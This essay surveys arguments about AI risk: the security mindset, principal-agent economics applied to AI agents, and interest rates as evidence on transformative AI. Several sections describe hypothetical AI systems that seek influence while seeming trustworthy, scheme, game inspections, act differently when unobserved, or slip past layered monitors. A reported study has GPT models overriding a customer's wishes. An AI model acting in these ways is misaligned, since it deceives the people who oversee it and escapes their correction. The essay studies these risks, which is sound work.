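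Removing many small risks can also be worthwhile. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the workforce that labels an AI's training data, but he can imagine perhaps a hundred scenarios that are about as plausible. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%.

### Where more effort pays

His last reason comes from Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Amber has invested in a company that plans to send drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, isn't worried that someone might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber wants Coral to advise him anyway, because raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would have a high expected value.

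Coral replies that advice doesn't add percentage points. At best it multiplies the odds. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice makes success five times as likely, they become 200,000 to 1, and the project is still almost certain to fail. On a logistic curve, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

where *x* measures how far the work done exceeds the difficulty of the problem. Each equal step in *x* multiplies the odds by the same amount. The slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small step raises the probability most when *p* is 50%.

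| Chance of success before | After multiplying the odds by five | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

Shlegeris concluded that people who think disaster is unlikely should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, because extra effort makes little difference where success is nearly certain. People who expect disaster should instead work on scenarios that are better than they expect. This is expected-value reasoning, even when it leads an optimist to work only on bad outcomes.

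Yudkowsky also considers when security is worth the extra development time. Coral says that a secure version of a new kind of system takes at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. Coral thinks developers do better to fix faults as they appear if the software handles no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone. Yudkowsky invented the million-to-one odds against Mr Topaz for the story. The curve shows how to use such an estimate but not how to find one, and people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about where on the curve humanity stands.

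### Training doesn't fight back

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two machine learning researchers, reject much of the comparison with security. Pope argued in 2023 that the laws governing training are not an opponent, because they don't search a developer's plan for weak points. He accepts that a security mindset is right once a misaligned AI exists, but thinks the main task is to avoid creating one, and that security experience is a poor guide to how hard that is. Arbital also says that an AI isn't an adversary if everything goes right, but calls that a large "if".

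*IABIED Book Review* summarises Pope's examples of how neural networks behave differently from the systems that security engineers know. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model often causes little loss of performance, while swapping two parts of a rocket would destroy it. Adding a pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity can give it an ability or remove one, but a similar change to a cryptographic protocol would probably break it. Larger networks also tend to be more robust, whereas larger programs usually have more places to attack.

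These examples are strong evidence against treating every small error in training as fatal, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone deliberately searches for a harmful change. Researchers chose the stickers on the stop sign for their power to do harm, but nobody chose the swap of two layers for that reason.

Pope and Belrose have also attacked the claim that most possible networks are bad. They point out that a similar counting argument would imply that neural networks can't learn. Infinitely many complicated curves pass exactly through any set of data points, and almost all of them give absurd predictions between and beyond the points. A large network could represent an enormous number of these curves. Yet trained networks regularly do well on new data, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. So we can't infer much from the number of bad networks unless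 we know which networks training favours.

This is a good answer to the counting argument on its own, but doing well on new data doesn't guarantee that an AI has learned the right goal. In 2022, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, always putting the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same score in training. Putting the coin in varied places during training helps, which supports Pope's view that developers can correct such mistakes without outwitting an adversary. Correction is harder if a capable AI already has the wrong goal and understands that retraining would change it. The AI would then have a reason to hide its goal, and the security comparison would apply again.

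Pope and Belrose's essay *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) relies on evidence from language models. GPT-4's moral judgements already largely agreed with common sense, and human values appear throughout the books and conversations that language models train on. Pope and Belrose expected AI to understand those values well before it could do anything dangerous. They also stress that developers can read and adjust every number in a network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Language models acquired common sense without anyone programming it rule by rule, which is hard to reconcile with the principle in *Security Mindset*, an essay by a teacher of software security, that a system will suffer any failure it was not designed to withstand.

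Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, that a machine trained to predict birds doesn't become a bird. Training an AI to seem friendly may likewise produce something that seems friendly only in situations like those in its training. Friendly behaviour from current models can't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, takes a middle position. It calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still argues that alignment is hard and unsolved.

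The essay *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* complains, as Herley did about password rules, that no observation could count against the theory. It favors research on faults that can already be observed, such as flattering users or cheating to get a high score. The coin experiment shows that some parts of the security argument are testable. Researchers can measure how often training produces a wrong goal, or how often a model behaves differently when its input indicates that nobody is checking. The claim about the first superintelligence is much harder to test in advance, and Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction depends on it.

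### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reason more like economic historians in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slow process of changing how organisations work to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation slows adoption further. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread over decades, leaving time to notice and correct problems.

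They also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. A system that took instructions as perversely as Bur's medical adviser would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The controls they propose include monitoring, automatic shut-offs and least privilege, the security rule that each program gets only the access its task requires. They distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe and recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure. They think restricting advanced AI to a few organisations would make society more fragile by creating single points of failure.

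A gradual trial works well against blunders. If a system makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks will almost certainly reveal the problem. But a system that behaves well until it has more power would pass a trial of any length. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle with tests before and after release. That is plausible for models whose deceptions people can catch, but their view depends on people still being able to catch them as models improve, and Yudkowsky argues that people won't be able to.

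Slow adoption also doesn't protect against people who can use AI without permission. The criminals Britain's cyber agency described in November 2026 didn't have to wait for a regulator or redesign a factory first. But Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience fits that episode, since the agency thought ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread within the next few years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when AI will reach that level.

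*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* expects AI to enter the economy gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which AGI arrives, and infers that there will be no buffer period in which to prepare. It recommends several imperfect layers of protection, often called the Swiss cheese approach because the holes in one slice rarely line up with those in the next. Coral instead wants one main defence that should hold by itself, with the others as backups.

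Suppose three independent layers each miss one harmful action in ten. Together they miss one in 1,000, which is excellent protection against accidents. An opponent that can try 1,000 different routes has a 63% chance of getting through. But if the overseers notice even 1% of the failed attempts and shut the system down when they do, the opponent's chance of succeeding before the shutdown is only about 9%. This protection depends on the overseers being able to see the attempts. An opponent that can work out privately which route will succeed may get through on its first visible attempt.

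## The dispute over AI agents and the economics of delegation

An owner who hires a manager faces a milder version of the alignment problem. The manager has their own interests and knows things the owner doesn't, and the owner can't watch them all day. Economists call this a principal-agent problem and have studied it since the 1970s. The owner is the principal and the manager is the agent. Delegating to people often goes wrong but seldom ruins the principal. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used principal-agent research to argue against AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's account of AI catastrophe.

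### Christiano's two scenarios

The first scenario in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is a slow failure, unlike the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. Someone who wants a voter to support a candidate can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping the voter judge whether the candidate would be good for the country is harder, because nobody can score the result quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it favours goals that are easy to measure. A police force run this way might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company might raise its profits by manipulating its customers.

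People would correct the measures for a while, until the whole system became too complicated for them to follow. Christiano expects people to get richer during much of this, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the second scenario, training keeps whichever systems score well, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake has reason to score well because people give more work to systems that perform. If developers then favour systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. Eventually a war or a serious cyberattack might suddenly make many automated systems fail together, when people could no longer recover without them. The influence-seeking systems would then have nothing to gain from cooperating. Christiano was unsure how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible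 that it would by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would do so almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent it.

### Hanson's reply

Years earlier, Hanson had used the economics of growth to argue with Yudkowsky about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the world. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) he turned to the economics of delegation. An agent that uses real resources must be paid, and its agency rent is whatever it earns above the minimum needed to hire it. It can earn this rent because the principal cannot see everything it knows or does. The principal may also get less useful work than a perfectly loyal agent would do.

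Hanson found it plausible that losses to rents and poor service grow in proportion to the work AI agents do. If the agents did twice as much, people's gains and losses would both double, so people would still benefit overall. He read Christiano as predicting that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up catastrophically worse off, and he knew of nothing in the research to support that.

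Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. But they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. They usually assume in their models that the agent reasons perfectly, and the losses are still only modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. He doubted that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off, and thought that anyone who considered AI a radical exception should have to argue for it.

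Some of the problems on Hanson's list could get worse with AI, because copies of one model may coordinate more easily than strangers do. But one copy can also replace another, which makes each less able to extract rents.

### The price of hidden effort

A small model shows why the losses are usually modest. A project is worth 100 to its owner if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Hard work costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds, and can't pay the agent less than zero. If the owner offers a bonus *b* for success, the agent works hard when

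0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*

so the bonus must be at least 25. Expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20. Subtracting the 10 that the work costs the agent leaves an agency rent of 10.

The owner keeps 80 − 20 = 60 on average. If the owner could see the agent working, they would pay only 10 and keep 70, so hidden effort costs them 10. It could never cost them more than 30, because they can always offer no bonus and keep the 40 that lazy work is worth.

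The rent exists because the owner can't fine the agent. If the agent received 15 for success and paid a fine of 10 for failure, working hard would earn it 12 − 2 = 10 on average, which equals the cost of the effort, and the rent would disappear. Competition between agents can also remove the rent, but only if they can pay for the job in advance.

The agent in this model already chooses its best option, so better reasoning changes nothing. Greater ability can even help the owner. If it cuts the agent's cost of hard work from 10 to 4, the bonus falls to 10, the rent falls to 4 and the owner keeps 72 instead of 60. If every amount of money in the original model grows tenfold, the rent rises to 100 and the owner's share to 600, as Hanson's proportional rule suggests.

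The answer changes if the agent instead learns to make lazy work pass the owner's inspection 70% of the time. Hard work still passes 80% of the time, so the bonus needed to make hard work worthwhile for the agent rises to 10 / (0.8 − 0.7) = 100. Expected pay is now 80, which equals the project's average value, and the rent is 70. The owner would do better to drop the bonus and accept lazy work worth 40. This resembles Christiano's first scenario, in which machines get better at passing tests than at doing what the tests are meant to measure. Even so, the owner's result falls only from 60 to 40, provided that lazy work is the worst thing the agent can do.

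### Deposed kings and enforceable contracts

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, responded to Hanson's example of a child monarch with historical cases. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, removed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong added that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too. He argued that economists find modest losses because they study places where courts and rivals punish agents who abuse their position, and that nobody could count on such institutions to restrain a powerful AI.

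Hanson replied that researchers in law and political science use agency theory too, and that a few examples don't show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. A commenter on Armstrong's essay pointed out that the useful comparison is between child rulers and adult ones. If advisers deposed both at the same rate, the gap in ability wouldn't seem to matter, but nobody in the exchange supplied those rates.

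Armstrong's point about enforcement doesn't depend on them. The bonus of 25 works only if the agent can't simply take the money. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the exchange in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and agreed that most models assume enforceable contracts, an assumption that would be implausible if AI systems could overpower the police and the courts. But they expected people to stop using AI agents after noticing that they couldn't enforce agreements with them. That expectation is reasonable if the first violations are small and visible, but in Christiano's second scenario the systems keep their agreements until people can no longer do without the systems.

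Developers might not need courts if they can build the contract into the system. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the reward function used to train an AI system to a contract. Both leave gaps because nobody can anticipate every situation. People fill the gaps in their contracts with law and custom. A gardener who has agreed to clear the weeds knows not to burn down the shed, even though the agreement doesn't mention it. An AI system has only its reward function unless someone finds a way to teach it law and custom too.

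They also point to economic research that supports part of Christiano's first scenario. When only some of an agent's tasks can be measured, strong rewards for those tasks can make the agent neglect the others, and the principal may do better with weaker rewards. So economists had already studied the problem of getting only what one measures, but they hadn't concluded that it leads to catastrophe.

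### An action the owner never listed

The model of the project also assumes that the owner knows everything the agent could do. Suppose the agent has a third option that the owner never thought of, which is worth 12 to the agent, from a source outside the contract, and costs the owner 1,000. With a bonus of 25, hard work and laziness are each worth 10 to the agent, so it takes the third option. The agent gains only 2 more than before, but the owner loses 1,000 instead of making the expected 60, so the small rent no longer limits the loss.

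The owner could have prevented this with a bonus slightly above 27.5, which makes hard work worth more than 12 to the agent and costs the owner about 2 more on average. By expected value, that is worth paying if the chance that the option exists is above about 1 in 530. But to choose that bonus, the owner has to know what the option is, or at least how much it is worth to the agent.

Carlier and Davidson borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a machine to stop the oceans from turning acidic. The machine develops a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. They observe that nearly all agency models assume the principal knows every available action. Such models can't be used to show that this kind of accident won't happen, because their assumptions already exclude it.

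They also looked for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal, and found two after a long search and conversations with several specialists. Hanson had written that some such models exist and don't produce huge rents. When a commenter asked for references, he replied with literature searches and three papers. The commenter reported that in all three the principal reasoned at least as well as the agent. Very little of this large body of research covers the case in dispute.

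Carlier and Davidson doubted that new models would help much, because the modeller would have to assume which actions the principal overlooks, and the result would follow almost directly from that assumption. Hanson disagreed in a reply collected in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*. He argued that the model of supply and demand is useful even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. Real principals also overlook things all the time, he said, and if these oversights caused a large share of real agency problems, economists would have good reason to model them. He concluded that his critics had to claim either that AI would make oversights very different in kind or scale, or that such models would be worth building.

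Carlier and Davidson accepted that the older AI scenarios, such as Yudkowsky's, imply oversights on a very different scale from those seen in the past. They agreed that this counts against those scenarios, but said that the difference follows fairly naturally if AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent than people.

Hanson also objected to Carlier and Davidson's summary of his position. They had written that he considered the research strong evidence against very high rents, when he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with those who expected them. He complained that anyone can dismiss any theory by saying that its assumptions might be wrong. That complaint is fair against a general objection, but Carlier and Davidson had a particular assumption in mind, one that turns a gain of 60 into a loss of 1,000 in the example above. Deciding who bears the burden of argument doesn't establish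 how many harmful options a system discovers as it becomes more capable, and neither side had measured that.

### Small rents and lasting influence

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether he was predicting enormous agency rents. He said he wasn't, and that he expected AI agents to earn ordinary rents, which would add up until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did. People could be richer than before and still lose, because they also care about their share of that influence.

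Suppose the owner keeps 60 from each project and an AI agent keeps 10, as in the original model. If owners save a twentieth of their share, or 3, and the agents save all of theirs, the agents will own about 77% of the new savings, even though no project has gone badly for its owner.

Agency theory can predict the size of the rent but not what the agent later does with it. In Carlier and Davidson's example, if an employee buys a gun with their wages and shoots their employer, the death isn't an agency rent. They concluded that the theory is consistent with Christiano's scenarios but provides little evidence about whether they will happen.

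Christiano's clarification removes much of the original disagreement, although Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading had been reasonable. Christiano had written that the measures would "come apart" from what people want, which suggests that life gets worse. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on Carlier and Davidson's draft, noted that societies have relied on more measures and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, while life has mostly improved. This is good evidence against the idea that measurement makes life steadily worse, but weaker evidence about systems that could use their own savings.

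Whether AI systems will have savings is also unclear. Many stop running when a task ends, and none needs a wage in the usual sense, though Carlier and Davidson suggest that an agent could take its rent as computing power. Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems could become rich through rents, because their owners would get the rest of what they earn.

### Carroll's contract for unknown actions

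Some economists had already tried to design contracts for a principal who doesn't know everything the agent can do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) imagines a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but doesn't know what the others are or how likely they are to exist. The principal judges each contract by its worst expected profit over every set of actions that includes the known ones. Carroll proved that no single contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

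*Robust Incentives for Effort* (2013) works through a small case. The agent has a known action that produces 90 on average and costs the agent 10. If the agent is paid one-third of what it produces, that action brings it 30 − 10 = 20 on average. The agent will do something unexpected only if that brings at least 20 after costs, so its average pay must be at least 20. The owner keeps twice what the agent is paid, and therefore gets at least 40 on average, whatever the unexpected action is.

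A contract that pays for reaching a target is less safe for the owner than one that pays a share of output. Suppose the owner pays a flat 30 for any output of at least 45. The known action still earns the agent 20. But if the agent discovers a trick that costs nothing and produces exactly 45, it will use the trick to earn 30, and the owner will keep only 15. Under the one-third share, the same trick would earn the agent only 15, so the agent would stay with the known action and the owner would keep 60.

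For a share *α*, the guarantee in this example is

(1 − *α*)/*α* × (90*α* − 10)

The first factor is what the owner keeps for each unit paid to the agent, and the second is what the agent earns from the known action. The guarantee is largest when *α* is the square root of 10/90, which is one-third.

| Agent's share | Agent's gain from the known action | Owner's profit from the known action | Owner's guaranteed profit |
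|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 8 | 72 | 32 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 1/2 | 35 | 45 | 35 |

An owner who was certain that the agent could only take the known action or do nothing would offer a one-ninth share and keep 80. But at that share the agent gains nothing from the known action, so it will prefer any trick that pays it even a little. Raising the share to one-third costs the owner 20 if there are no tricks, but raises the owner's guaranteed payoff from 0 to 40.

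Carroll's principal, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision maker, judges each option by its lowest possible expected payoff. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, found that a principal can usually do even better by choosing at random between linear contracts, just as the defender in the guarding game gains by posting guards at random. Randomizing helps only if the worst case is fixed before the principal makes the random choice.

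Carroll's result shows that economists can reason about actions nobody has foreseen, but it doesn't solve the problem in the example with the loss of 1,000. His agent cares only about its pay and the cost of its effort, while the agent in that example gained 12 from another source. A shared reward also protects the owner much less from large losses than from poor work. Carroll measures output from the worst possible result, which he sets at zero. If the worst result is a loss of 1,000, the known action's output counts as 1,090 instead of 90. The best share to offer the agent is then a little under 10%, so the owner pays about 104 for work worth 90. Even that contract guarantees only that the owner loses no more than about 109, so an owner who reasons from the worst case wouldn't hire the agent.

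### Language models as agents

In 2019 Hanson also argued that it was too early to work on these problems. He wrote that worrying about nuclear weapons in the year 1000 would have been a waste of effort. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he told AI Impacts that people would know more later and that the resources had other uses in the meantime. That argument has weakened as companies have begun to sell AI agents. In January 2025 OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, which shops and books flights through a web browser. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses Operator to introduce a legal and economic study of how well the old remedies for agency problems suit AI agents.

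Some problems of delegation carry over easily to AI agents. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of an online shop can measure the shop's profit but cannot easily tell whether the agent made the money honestly. The remedies are harder to apply. A bonus motivates people because they want money, and an AI system may not want any. Developers could build one that cares about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest the bonus was supposed to fix. Kolt also thinks many failures come from a lack of competence, which no bonus can correct.

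People can't easily monitor AI agents that work much faster than they do. Other AI agents can do the monitoring, but Kolt warns that they may have the same faults as the agents they monitor. He doesn't expect the existing law of agency to be enough and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to establish who is liable for harm.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more confident about the economic tools. They consider systems in which one language model divides a task among several others. The supervising model doesn't have access to everything the others have read, and checking every step would remove most of the benefit of delegating. They sort scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues a goal of its own, into two standard categories. If a system is already acting against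 its principal and hiding it, that is moral hazard, the economists' term for hidden action. If it behaves well to win trust that it plans to use later, that is adverse selection, or hidden information about what kind of agent it is.

Better monitoring and rewards tied to results can reduce moral hazard, while adverse selection requires tests that separate aligned systems from those that only appear aligned. Rauba and colleagues don't design such a test, and they admit that it isn't clear what counts as a contract with a language model. They suggest treating public release as the moment of hiring. They also assume that language models pursue goals consistently enough for incentives to work on them, an assumption they consider more natural for trained systems than for people.

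*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers ordinary commercial contracts that bill by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. A customer who pays this way can't see how much useful effort the agent makes, and the agent may not share the customer's interest in a good result. The paper proposes paying the agent a share of the value it produces, and predicts the share at which the agent switches from one model to another. This resembles Carroll's contract, but the paper assumes the linear form and treats the possible choices as known. Carroll warned against using his theorem to justify simply assuming a linear contract. The table above shows why, since the best share is one-ninth when the owner knows all the options and one-third when there may be others.

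*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) deals with an agent that has mistaken beliefs. In the project example, suppose the agent thinks that hard work raises the chance of success from 0.4 to only 0.6. A bonus of 25 will no longer persuade it to work, so the owner has to offer 10 / (0.6 − 0.4) = 50. The paper's method estimates the agent's beliefs and then calculates the cheapest contract that works. It assumes that the principal understands the world correctly and the agent doesn't, whereas Hanson's critics worried about the reverse.

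Experiments can test whether language models respond to incentives as these theories assume. A commenter on Hanson's post described a 2023 study in which Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task where the models' existing values conflicted with the customer's wishes. Both models overrode the customer. GPT-3.5 adapted its behaviour more to what each party knew, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values it had learned in training. Such rigidity may make an agent dependable or stubborn, and it makes a bonus unlikely to change the agent's behaviour.

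*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) sets up a game in which one model can pay to gather information that mainly helps a teammate. The paper records separately whether the first model gathers the information, whether it passes it on and whether the teammate uses it, so researchers can distinguish a lack of effort from poor communication.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes directly measuring how an agent responds to a contract, since a contract is an incentive only if it can change the agent's behaviour. In the project example, a researcher could offer bonuses of 20 and 30 and see whether the agent works harder for the larger one. If it works equally hard for both, the calculation that produced 25 doesn't apply to it. For agents that work for the same person over weeks, the contract can also include things other than money, such as a reputation or the right to keep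 their memory.

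## Reading AI risk from interest rates

Hanson and his critics argued about AI systems that don't exist yet, so neither side had much data. Bond prices offer some indirect evidence, because anyone who lends money for thirty years has a reason to think about what the world will be like when the loan is due. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used those prices in *AGI and the EMH* to work out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy or end human life. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors know, because anyone who spots an error can profit from it.

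Chow and colleagues base their argument on the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns above inflation. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead. If many people expected either outcome, savings would be scarce and borrowers would have to pay higher real rates. Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating its probability.

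The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023, since retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*), counts AI as "transformative" only if it leads to economic growth above 30% a year or to human extinction. The prospect of either would push real rates up, so a low rate is evidence against both. Share prices are harder to interpret, since faster growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

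### Impatience, extinction and growth

The argument rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate *r*:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is the extra return people want simply for waiting (impatience), *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. The parameter *γ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Someone with a high *γ* who expects to be rich later wants to spend some of that wealth now.

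With impatience of 1%, a *γ* of 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, growth of 10% gives 11%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction adds 5 percentage points to each of these rates.

Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers interest rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. In a common version of the formula, the rate falls by *γ*² times half the variance of growth. If average growth doubled from 2% to 4% but its standard deviation rose from zero to 20 percentage points, the two effects would cancel and the rate would stay at 3%.

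Growth also raises the interest rate only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, people may still value an extra dollar highly when they are rich, and may keep saving. The same could happen if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours. Neither exception changes how extinction risk affects the rate.

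To check the link between growth and interest rates, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so they didn't have to guess how much inflation investors expected. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap heavily, so the charts contain much less independent evidence than their number of points suggests. Chow and colleagues found a similar link in surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and when they used surges in valuable patents as a source of changed expectations. All this evidence comes from ordinary growth rates, so applying the link to 30% growth relies on theory alone.

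### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for the effect over shorter periods. The July 2026 version tracks US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price.) If a release makes investors expect faster growth or greater danger, yields should rise. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

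To test whether this was luck, they picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured the changes around those dates. After correcting for the number of different bonds they examined, a change as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time when measured over 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 13% of the time when measured over 30.

They then sorted the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict events, changed around the time of each one. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. The chance of such a result by luck was below 1% for the shorter period and 4% for the longer one. Yields didn't rise around the other 13.

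The 2025 version covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found falling yields. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question with "No". The 2026 version instead concludes that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of bonds unrelated to AI.

If the formula explains the fall, then with a *γ* of 2 each release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by nearly 3 points. Investors would therefore have had to put that chance at a minimum of about 3% before most of them had heard of ChatGPT, which is hard to believe.

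A change in the chance of extinction also can't be the whole explanation. All bonds would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should change the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity by the same proportion. But at longer maturities, the ratio between their prices changed.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations for falling yields. AI may enrich people who own shares while lowering the incomes of those who buy safe bonds, or it may enrich wealthy people who save most of what they gain. Either would lower yields even if the economy grew faster. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields point to slower growth. They suggest that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default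 barely moved around the releases. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rise around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors apparently react to AI news, but whether yields rise or fall is poor evidence of what they expect.

### Real yields in late 2026

The ten-year US real yield was 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). An August auction of 30-year inflation-linked bonds had produced a real yield of 2.973%, half a percentage point more than in February and the highest in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). A reader of *AGI and the EMH* might take these yields as a sign that investors were starting to expect transformative AI.

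The rise in bond yields has more ordinary explanations. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025. Meanwhile, the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of national income, central banks had stopped buying bonds, and traders expected them to raise interest rates. About 80% of finance experts in an October poll agreed that worsening government finances had contributed substantially to the rise (Clark Center Forum, *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026).

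*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) treats the sharp fall in AI shares in early November as a natural experiment. If AI borrowing had been driving yields up, yields should have dropped once investors doubted that the data centres would be built. They hardly moved, which Brooks takes as evidence that deficits were driving them up instead. One week is a small sample, though, and yields did fall when AI shares dipped in October.

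AI companies' borrowing also differs from what the original argument described, because a company can borrow billions for data centres when it expects good profits, even if nobody expects 30% growth. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin agreed that such borrowing was probably raising rates already. He said that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates, and that the test rules out only extreme growth arriving soon. That narrower claim is convincing, because moving from 2% growth to 30% adds 28 points in the formula, and no deficit or surplus of savings is likely to hide an effect that large.

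### Betting on the end of the world

Chow and colleagues argue that a person who expects doom can act on that belief by borrowing and spending. They are answering the objection that prices won't reflect the belief, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone dies and investors therefore have no reason to trade on it. Someone who borrows $100,000 for thirty years at a real rate of 3%, with nothing due until the end, will then owe about $243,000 in today's money. If the world ends in year 29, they never repay the loan.

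Few people can get such a loan. Lenders want monthly payments and collateral, and they charge households higher interest than governments. A person who thinks extinction is 50% likely also has to plan for the other 50%, in which they are old and deeply in debt. They could stop saving for retirement without needing a lender, but that would affect interest rates only if many people did it.

An investor can instead bet that rates will rise before a catastrophe. If the real yield on a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years goes from 3% to 5%, its price falls by 44%, and anyone who has bet against it profits. This works only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the money. If an AI caused a catastrophe without warning, the investor would make no profit. The bet can also make money for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who bet against 30-year inflation-linked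 bonds in February 2026 because of AI would have been well ahead by August, possibly because the deficit had pushed yields up.

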